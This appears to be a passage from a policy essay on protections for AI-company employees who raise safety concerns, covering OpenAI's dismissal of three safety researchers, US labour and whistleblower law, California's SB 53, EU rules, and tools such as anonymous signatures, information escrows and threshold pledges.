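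On 29 October, 20 House Democrats asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked him to promise not to fire staff who shared safety information. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have published any.

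### Whether it was retaliation

The strongest reason for suspicion is the choice of people. One observer quoted by thezvi linked the three to the July petition, the Hugging Face investigation and the campaign for readable reasoning, which she considered OpenAI's biggest recent safety developments. If the company wanted to weaken all three efforts with as few dismissals as possible, these people would have been among the best choices. The lack of written reasons and the timing, less than three weeks after Altman had promised outside evaluators more access, add to the suspicion.

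*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026) accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly doing so. But OpenAI could consistently support sharing information with evaluators and still punish employees who do so without its approval. Anthropic has made a similar distinction. It tells employees to share information with METR but excludes some categories, including its models' designs, because of the risk of leaks.

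OpenAI also had real secrets to protect. In October federal agents arrested one of its engineers and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The researchers counted 394 OpenAI employees who had signed the July petition, so signing alone evidently didn't lead to dismissal.

OpenAI may also have investigated in good faith and still dismissed mostly safety advocates. An investigator looking for a leak to an outside safety researcher will naturally start with the employees who talk to such researchers most. The more calls and messages they exchange, the more the investigator can find that looks suspicious or breaks some rule. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni said part of him hoped for an innocent explanation, a badly run investigation by tired and paranoid people.

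The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI retaliated. It would help to know whether its investigators found similar conduct among employees who had not criticised the company and, if so, what happened to those employees. An employer that punishes only its critics for something many employees do is retaliating, even if the rule is reasonable and the critics broke it.

### How colleagues interpreted the dismissals

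Colleagues had to react to the dismissals without knowing OpenAI's full reasons. Korbak told the Journal that employees were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He had presumably heard this from friends, who may have been more worried than most employees, and he had an interest in showing that the dismissals had done harm. Still, he was probably better placed than any journalist to hear what frightened employees were saying.

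Some former employees, who could speak more freely than current staff, were openly critical. Pamela Mishkin warned staff at OpenAI and other AI companies that they could be fired at any moment. Girish Sastry said OpenAI had a history of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget.

OpenAI's managers evidently thought employees needed reassurance. On 7 October, the day before the letter became public, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company did not fire people for raising concerns, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes a debate inside the company about the dismissals. No published survey shows how many employees believed the memo.

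### Whether employees then spoke less

Some weeks after the dismissals, thezvi observed that no one at OpenAI had commented on them publicly. This is consistent with a chilling effect, but employees of most companies would avoid discussing why a colleague was fired, especially if they didn't know. Their silence about the dismissals also doesn't show that they were silent about safety.

The public criticism that did follow came mainly from people who had left. On 3 October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major product launches, published an essay in The Atlantic titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He argued that AI companies should plan as slowly and carefully as nuclear power plants do. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* mentions that he had hired a public relations firm, so he had probably decided to speak before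 1 October. The dismissals did not deter him from publishing, but the essay does not show that they prompted him to.

OpenAI's dismissals did not deter Google employees from criticising Google. Liguori gave her interview about Google's military work three weeks after the dismissals, and dozens of her colleagues then discussed their contracts internally. But they could infer little about their own risk from OpenAI's conduct, because they had a different employer.

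The three researchers kept criticising OpenAI. In November it announced that four outside organisations would assess its safety work from inside the company. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that all three called this a retreat from Altman's promise. Like Nasr after Microsoft dismissed him, they no longer had a job to lose, but they had also lost access to new information.

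A chilling effect would be easiest to measure with data that isn't public, such as how many concerns employees raise internally or how often they contact outside researchers. No one seems to have compared these numbers before and after 1 October. There is good evidence that some people feared a chilling effect, weaker evidence that many employees felt one, and too little evidence to show that employees spoke less about safety.

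Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies worry about employees deciding they are working for the bad guys, because that makes skilled people harder to hire and keep. A dismissal that looks like retaliation could therefore lead to resignations, which gives managers a reason to avoid frightening their staff. No report attributes a resignation to the October dismissals, but people who want to leave may be waiting until their shares vest or they find another job.

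### Why unclear rules can deter even if the dismissals were justified

The three researchers wrote that if normal conduct could suddenly lead to dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". OpenAI says its policies were clear. Both could be right, because managers can routinely let people break a clear written rule. Korbak said using disappearing messages was ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley. If many employees used them for work, they might now wonder whether the company could cite it against them.

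Suppose an engineer has ten useful conversations a month with outside safety researchers, and in one of those conversations she would reveal something her company forbids her to share. That conversation carries a 5% chance that the company will find out and dismiss her, which would cost her $4 million, so its expected cost is $200,000.

If the rule is clear, she skips the forbidden conversation and has the other nine without risk. If she can't tell which of the ten is forbidden, each has an expected cost of $20,000, and she will give up all ten unless a conversation is worth more than that to her. The company in this example dismisses only people who have broken its rule, but it also deters nine harmless conversations.

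Dismissals can make this worse by leading her to think that more is forbidden. She might have believed that only one conversation in 100 broke a rule, for an expected cost of $2,000 each. After seeing three colleagues with similar habits lose their jobs, she might raise her estimate to one in ten, and the cost to $20,000. An explanation of what they had done wrong could reassure her that her own conduct was different. OpenAI may have had legal or ethical reasons to keep those details private, as thezvi acknowledges, but it could have explained the rule without discussing the people.

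Clear but restrictive rules can also deter employees. Under the terms OpenAI agreed in November with Apollo Research, one of the four outside assessors, the company approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But an engineer who wants to report a problem without alerting her managers now knows that she can't do so through Apollo.

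## Legal protection and tools for sharing the risk

An OpenAI engineer who doesn't want to involve her managers could take her concern to a government agency. Whether American law protects her depends on what she reports and whom she tells. Whistleblower laws mostly protect individuals who report wrongdoing, while labour law protects groups who complain about their working conditions. A joint public letter about a dangerous product may not qualify for protection under either.

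### Acting together under US labour law

The National Labor Relations Act protects concerted activity, which means employees acting together, or for one another, over their working conditions. The NLRB's *Employee Rights* confirms that this protection covers employees without a union. OnLabor's *Miller Plastic Explores Concertedness but Leaves Mutual Aid or Protection* explains that the activity must be concerted and that its purpose must be employees' "mutual aid or protection".

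Suppose an engineer complains, purely on her own behalf, that 80-hour weeks before a launch are making her ill. The National Labor Relations Act doesn't stop her employer from dismissing her for that. If she and one colleague complain together, the employer can't lawfully dismiss either of them for it. In the safety-in-numbers model, each new signer makes the others a little safer, but this legal protection doesn't increase after the second person joins.

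An employee acting alone can also be protected when raising a group's complaint or trying to start group action, according to the NLRB's *Concerted Activity*. An organiser who emails colleagues to propose a joint complaint about hours is therefore protected before anyone replies. Employees may take such complaints to the media, but they can lose protection if they publicly disparage the employer's products without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute. This is a problem for AI employees, whose main complaint is often that the product is dangerous.

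The Act doesn't protect supervisors. Congress excluded them in 1947 so that employers could rely on the loyalty of the people who direct staff on their behalf, and the Supreme Court later excluded managers who shape company policy for a similar reason. Supervisor status depends more on duties than on job title. A research lead who assigns work using her own judgement may qualify, while a famous scientist with no direct reports may not. Most of the directors and vice-presidents who signed the April 2026 letter to Google's chief executive probably had no protection under the Act.

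### When the protest is about a product

On 10 July 2026 the labour board's Division of Advice concluded that Microsoft had been entitled to dismiss the two organisers of the 2024 Gaza vigil because the event had too little to do with working conditions, according to Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026). The event also included a walkout, speeches and a fundraiser, and followed a petition against Microsoft's cloud contracts with the Israeli government. Redmond, who writes for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, adds that Microsoft had repeatedly told the organisers to move the event off company property. By his account, the Division found that the organisers' main aims were to end the contracts and raise awareness.

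The memo is legal advice to the board's staff, not a ruling by the board. Hugh Murray, an employment lawyer quoted in McCarter's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest*, said that such cases depend heavily on their facts and that a board under another administration could decide differently. An employee deciding now whether to join a protest therefore cannot be sure of legal protection.

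A protest about a wider cause can still be legally protected. In *Eastex v. NLRB*, the Supreme Court accepted that political advocacy may be protected when it advances "employees' interests as employees". Gaskins (2026), in *Sustainability Meets Solidarity*, argues that workers can use this rule to protect climate advocacy by presenting climate change as a workplace issue. By the same reasoning, the Amazon employees who warned in 2025 that the company's AI strategy threatened jobs had a better claim to protection than the Microsoft organisers. Adding one sentence about working conditions to a letter about weapons probably wouldn't be enough, since the analysis in the Microsoft memo focused on the protest's main aim.

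Crain (2024) goes further and argues that a company's public ethical commitments can become a working condition or fringe benefit. An engineer who joined Google partly because of its pledge not to develop AI for weapons could then say that the company made her job worse when it dropped the pledge. The Act would then cover many AI protests, but Crain is proposing a different reading of the law, and the Microsoft memo weighs against it.

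Employees who organise a protest may face retaliation even if it is about working conditions. LeClercq (2025) argues in *Labor Strife and Peace* that courts and the board have gradually weakened the Act's protection for non-union workers and left employers various ways to dismiss "workplace agitators". The cases at Google and Amazon took between one and three years to settle, so an organiser needs enough savings to wait for a remedy.

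### California's law on catastrophic risks

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) protects whistleblowers whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors, or a colleague with similar duties who has authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the state's AI safety law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial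 danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

The list of recipients does not include newspapers or outside evaluators. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out lawful federal activity, so the law offers little protection to a researcher who objects to a lawful military use of her company's model.

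Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that SB 53's protections leave out contractors, consultants, external auditors and most employees. She also suggests that reports of less dramatic harm should be protected. The law's threshold for harm is high, but it covers reports of danger, so an employee doesn't have to wait for an incident. Employees it leaves out can still report violations of SB 53 under California's older whistleblower law.

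Protected employees have the same rights whether they report a danger alone or together. If ten employees sign a report and seven are product engineers with no responsibility for safety, only the other three have those rights. The seven must rely on the older law, which protects reports of lawbreaking. A mixed group may do better to have a safety employee make the report than to have everyone sign it.

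SB 53 requires a court to consider the chilling effect on other protected employees when it decides whether to grant a temporary order, such as one that stops a dismissal while the case continues. The order can remain in force during an appeal. If courts use this power quickly, employers will find it harder to make an example of the first person who reports.

Large developers must also let protected employees report anonymously inside the company. They must send the reporter monthly updates and share the reports with directors every quarter. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports each year, starting in 2027, so there are no official figures yet on how many people have used the law.

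### The federal bill

On 15 May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their duties. They could report violations of federal law, security flaws that might let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could take these reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem.

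An employee who won her case would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. Her employer couldn't use a contract to make her give up these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration. If the Labor Department hadn't decided her case within 180 days, she could take it to federal court and ask for a jury trial.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late September Grassley had tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed almost the same protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. Lawmakers were still pushing in November to add chip export controls to the defence bill, according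 to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but it isn't clear whether the final version will include the whistleblower amendment. If neither the Act nor the amendment passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters, including the 22 groups mentioned in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, will have to start again.

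In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill of that name but find several gaps. The bill protects people who assist an official investigation, but doesn't explicitly protect someone who helps a colleague prepare a disclosure. It also leaves out staff of independent organizations that test a company's models, and anyone who goes to the press. METR isn't a permitted recipient of disclosures either, so the bill would not have protected Tomek Korbak for telling METR about a danger.

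Another gap is that the bill doesn't mention shares, and courts have disagreed over whether unvested shares count as lost pay. Suppose a dismissed engineer earned $300,000 a year, loses $4 million in unvested shares, and wins her case after two years but doesn't return to her job. An award of twice her lost salary would be $1.2 million, about 26% of her $4.6 million loss. If the law counted the shares, the employer would have much more to lose by dismissing her.

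Gitau and colleagues also propose protecting workers on visas. A worker on an H-1B, a common temporary visa for skilled staff, has about 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing her job, but the Labor Department's review of her complaint alone could take 180 days. The proposal would let her stay and work while the case continues if she can credibly show retaliation.

According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect AI employees of publicly traded companies who report securities or shareholder fraud. Anthropic's employees probably gained this protection when the company listed in November 2026. A researcher could use it to report that her company misled investors about safety, but not to report a danger that the company openly admits. Protection also depends on how the law defines who is covered. The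 Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress later closed that gap.

### Proving why someone lost her job

A court judging OpenAI's January 2026 dismissal of its safety executive would have to decide whether the company would have fired her for the alleged discrimination even if she had not opposed erotica on ChatGPT.

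Suppose a judge thought, based on the evidence, that there was a 60% chance OpenAI would have dismissed her even without the report. If she had to prove that it would have kept her, she would lose. Under SB 53 or the federal bill, she would only have to show that a protected report contributed to the decision, and the timing would help. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and 60% would almost certainly fall short.

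Neither would have helped her much in January, because erotica isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and the federal bill wasn't law. If it had been, she could have argued that the product endangered children, but she would also have had to show that OpenAI had failed to respond appropriately. The company could have pointed to the safeguards it had planned. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the requirement to show an inadequate response because it gives employers a ready defence.

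They would also presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of her making a protected report, as another California law does. The employer could still rebut the presumption. A manager who expects to be fired for misconduct might occasionally file a safety report to make firing him harder, but without the presumption an employee has to show a link between her report and her dismissal when most of the evidence is in her employer's files.

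### European rules

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and it was due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Once someone shows that she made a report and suffered harm, her employer must prove that it had other justified reasons for treating her that way. The directive also protects people who confidentially help her and colleagues who might suffer because of their connection to her. These added protections make it more useful to a small group than the American whistleblower rules.

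The directive also protects a whistleblower who goes public if she has told the authorities and they haven't acted properly within the time limit, usually three months. She can go straight to the press if she reasonably believes that the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's AI Office has opened its own reporting channel. Gitau and colleagues, two of whom advised on the channel, describe it as the first in the world to specialise in AI.

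These rules have limits that matter for the disputes at Google. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it usually wouldn't cover an objection to a defence contract. Google DeepMind's staff in London have to rely on British law instead.

| Rule | One person acting alone | What acting together adds |
|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Act | Protected only when acting for others or trying to involve them | Protection itself, from the second person onwards |
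| SB 53 | Protected if responsible for serious safety risks | No extra rights |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending) | Protected, including contractors | No extra rights, and helping a colleague isn't explicitly covered |
| EU directive | Protected when reporting breaches of EU law | Protection for helpers and connected colleagues |

### Anonymous signatures that someone has checked

None of these American rules would reliably protect people who sign a public letter opposing a military contract, so organisers have tried to keep employers from learning who signed. For *We Will Not Be Divided*, the February 2026 letter from Google and OpenAI staff, anonymous signers gave the organisers their names and evidence of employment. The organisers checked the evidence, added an anonymous signature to the list and then deleted the signer's identifying details.

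Checking signers stops outsiders from inflating the count. Deleting their names afterwards means that no one can later get them from the organisers through a hack or a court order. But it also means that an organiser can't contact anonymous signers to warn them about an investigation or ask them to sign a second letter.

Signers are in the most danger before their verification records are deleted. A confirmation sent to a work email address passes through the employer's systems, and a photograph of a staff badge reveals the signer's identity to whoever receives it. Organisers can instead ask a trusted colleague to vouch for a signer, but that colleague then knows who signed.

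Anonymity also depends on how many people the signature could belong to. If a letter lists an anonymous member of a four-person biosecurity team, each of the four has a 25% chance of being the signer. If two have already told their manager they refused, the chance rises to 50% for each of the other two. If the letter lists four anonymous members of that team, the manager knows who signed. Organisers can avoid this by listing only the company, although readers would then learn less about what the signers know.

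Anonymous signing is the most widely used of the tools. Hundreds of people signed the February letter and *Pacing the Frontier* anonymously, and there are no reports of an AI company unmasking any of them. That is encouraging, but companies may not have tried to identify them, particularly in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic supported *Pacing the Frontier*.

### Reports held until another arrives

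*Information Escrows* (2012), by the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, proposes using information escrows for allegations such as sexual harassment. A victim who is afraid to be the only accuser can deposit her allegation with an escrow, which passes it on only if someone else accuses the same person.

Callisto, a nonprofit, introduced a system of this kind in 2015 for survivors of sexual assault on American university campuses. In the current version, a survivor enters details that identify the attacker. If another survivor enters the same details, a counsellor contacts each of them separately and explains their options. Callisto reported in 2018 that about 15% of the survivors who used matching on its campus system had matched. Most were still waiting, but they had a dated record they could use later.

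Psst, a nonprofit for technology and government workers, applies a similar idea to workplace concerns. People deposit information in an encrypted online safe, and Psst's lawyers can connect those with related concerns. There don't seem to be public figures on how many AI employees have used it or what happened afterwards.

An escrow is more likely to help when more people saw the problem. If ten engineers saw it and each has a 10% chance of depositing a report, an engineer who deposits one has a 61% chance of a match. If only three saw it, her chance is 19%. An escrow is therefore better suited to a habit of skipping safety tests than to a single hidden incident. It is also poorly suited to urgent dangers, because a dangerous model could be released before anyone else reports it.

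Matching is probably harder for AI risks than for assaults, because two survivors can name the same man, while two engineers may describe the same fault in different words or report different symptoms of it. A strict matching rule could therefore miss real matches, and a loose one could group people with unrelated complaints.

An employer could also abuse the system. A manager who suspects that someone has deposited a report might submit a similar one to find out who it was. Checking that depositors work at the company wouldn't stop the manager, who works there too. The safest response is for a lawyer to question each depositor separately and reveal neither name until both agree, but this slows the process.

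SB 53 and the federal bill protect reports to specified authorities and people inside the company, but not deposits with a nonprofit escrow. An engineer who deposits confidential documents there could break her contract without gaining any protection. She would be safer asking for advice without revealing secrets. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service is designed for this and lets insiders ask independent experts questions anonymously.

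### How a pledge with a threshold of 300 would work

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, a May 2026 proposal, applies the conditional pledge to the development of more capable AI. Researchers would promise to stop this work for a set number of months if at least N people at each leading laboratory promised the same. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

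The proposed scheme has two stages:

1. An organisation surveys employees to find out whether they would accept any version of the pledge, and what would stop them.
2. If enough would, it builds a secure website that checks where each person works and keeps the names confidential. The site publishes a running count for each laboratory without identifying the laboratory, and it releases the names only if every laboratory reaches N.

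Nobody has tried it. The proposal's author was looking for feedback and for someone else to run it.

The advantage is easiest to see with a simpler pledge, in which people promise to sign a critical letter that is published only once 300 have promised. Suppose, as before, that the employer dismisses three signers at random, that dismissal costs $1 million and that signing is worth $10,000 to each person. The table compares this pledge with an ordinary letter, assuming that the pledge site keeps its list secret and that signing brings no benefit unless the names are published.

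| Names | Risk on an ordinary letter | Average result for each signer | Risk under the pledge | Average result for each signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | Loses $290,000 | 0% | $0 |
| 100 | 3% | Loses $20,000 | 0% | $0 |
| 299 | 1.003% | Loses about $33 | 0% | $0 |
| 300 | 1% | $0 | 1% | $0 |
| 400 | 0.75% | Gains $2,500 | 0.75% | Gains $2,500 |
| 600 | 0.5% | Gains $5,000 | 0.5% | Gains $5,000 |

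The pledge rules out every outcome in which a signer expects to lose. Once more than 300 people sign, it protects them no more than an ordinary letter would, so three people still lose their jobs. Organisers would do well to set the threshold somewhat above 300, so that signers expect to gain as soon as the letter is published.

Employees who pledge to stop work would give up much more. Three months without a $25,000 monthly salary would cost each of them $75,000, even if the company dismissed nobody. Their legal protection is also weak, because a walkout to slow AI development is about a product, like the protest at Microsoft, and because US labour law generally doesn't protect employees who come to work but refuse some of their tasks.

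### How a pledge could fail

A leak would bring back the risk that the threshold removed. If a list of ten names has a 10% chance of leaking, each person on it has a 3% chance of dismissal and an expected loss of $30,000. If the list has 100 names instead, the expected loss is $3,000 each. The earliest pledgers are again the most exposed, so a site needs its best security at the start. The proposal's author doubts that a work email address can be verified without risk.

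Some people would pledge without meaning it. This matters little for a letter, because the site can publish the names automatically, but it cannot make anyone stop work. In the Free State Project, 20,000 people promised to move to New Hampshire within five years of the 20,000th signature, which came in 2016. By the project's count, only about 6,000 (30%) had moved by 2022. At that rate, 300 pledges would produce 90 strikers, each with a 3.3% chance of dismissal, and organisers who wanted 300 strikers would need about 1,000 pledges. The true rate for a strike could be higher, because leaving a job for a few months is easier than moving house, or lower, because striking defies an employer.

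Managers could add false pledges to trigger the release of names early. If 50 of the 300 names were false, the letter would expose only 250 real signers, each with a 1.2% risk and an expected loss of $12,000. A delay between reaching the threshold and releasing the names would give organisers time to investigate, and requiring more than 300 pledges would also help.

A threshold can also be too high to reach. The proposal lists seven laboratories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it is 21%. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise this to 33%.

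The first-day list for *Pacing the Frontier* suggests that the difficulty is greater in practice. Google, with 191 signers, and Meta, with 62, would have missed a threshold of 300 at each company, even though the letter asked nobody to stop working. Only 18 signers came from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, so if xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek also had to meet the threshold, it could have been no higher than six. The organisers may not have reached many people at those three companies.

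Lowering the requirement for weaker laboratories would make the pledge easier to trigger but could reduce its effect. A reader commenting on the proposal estimated that the laboratories he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need xAI's staff to take part. He also suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that laboratories still needed their researchers but agreed that researchers might be losing their chance to have a major effect.

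According to the proposal, even an unsuccessful pledge would be useful because it would show governments that researchers are unwilling to act and that the industry can't regulate itself. But if few researchers signed, the reason might equally be that they distrust the website or fear losing a visa. Politicians could also conclude that few employees are worried.

### When the employer punishes the organisers anyway

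A pledge can't protect organisers if colleagues reveal who asked them to sign. Outsiders, like the organisers of the February letter, are harder to punish, but they may have more trouble winning employees' trust or reaching staff who don't use public forums.

Signers could also agree in advance to compensate anyone who loses their job. Covering three losses of $1 million each would cost 300 signers $10,000 each, or 600 signers $5,000 each. This equals the average loss each signer would face if the employer chose whom to fire at random, but no one would risk financial ruin, and the organisers would have the same cover as everyone else. The signers would need to pay the money to a trustee before the letter appeared, because promises to pay are easy to break once someone else has lost a job.

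A shared fund to replace the shares that dismissed employees lose could run out if the employer dismissed ten people instead of three. The AI Whistleblower Initiative already offers defence grants and helps insiders find legal and financial support, but no group of AI employees is known to have set up a fund large enough to replace lost shares.
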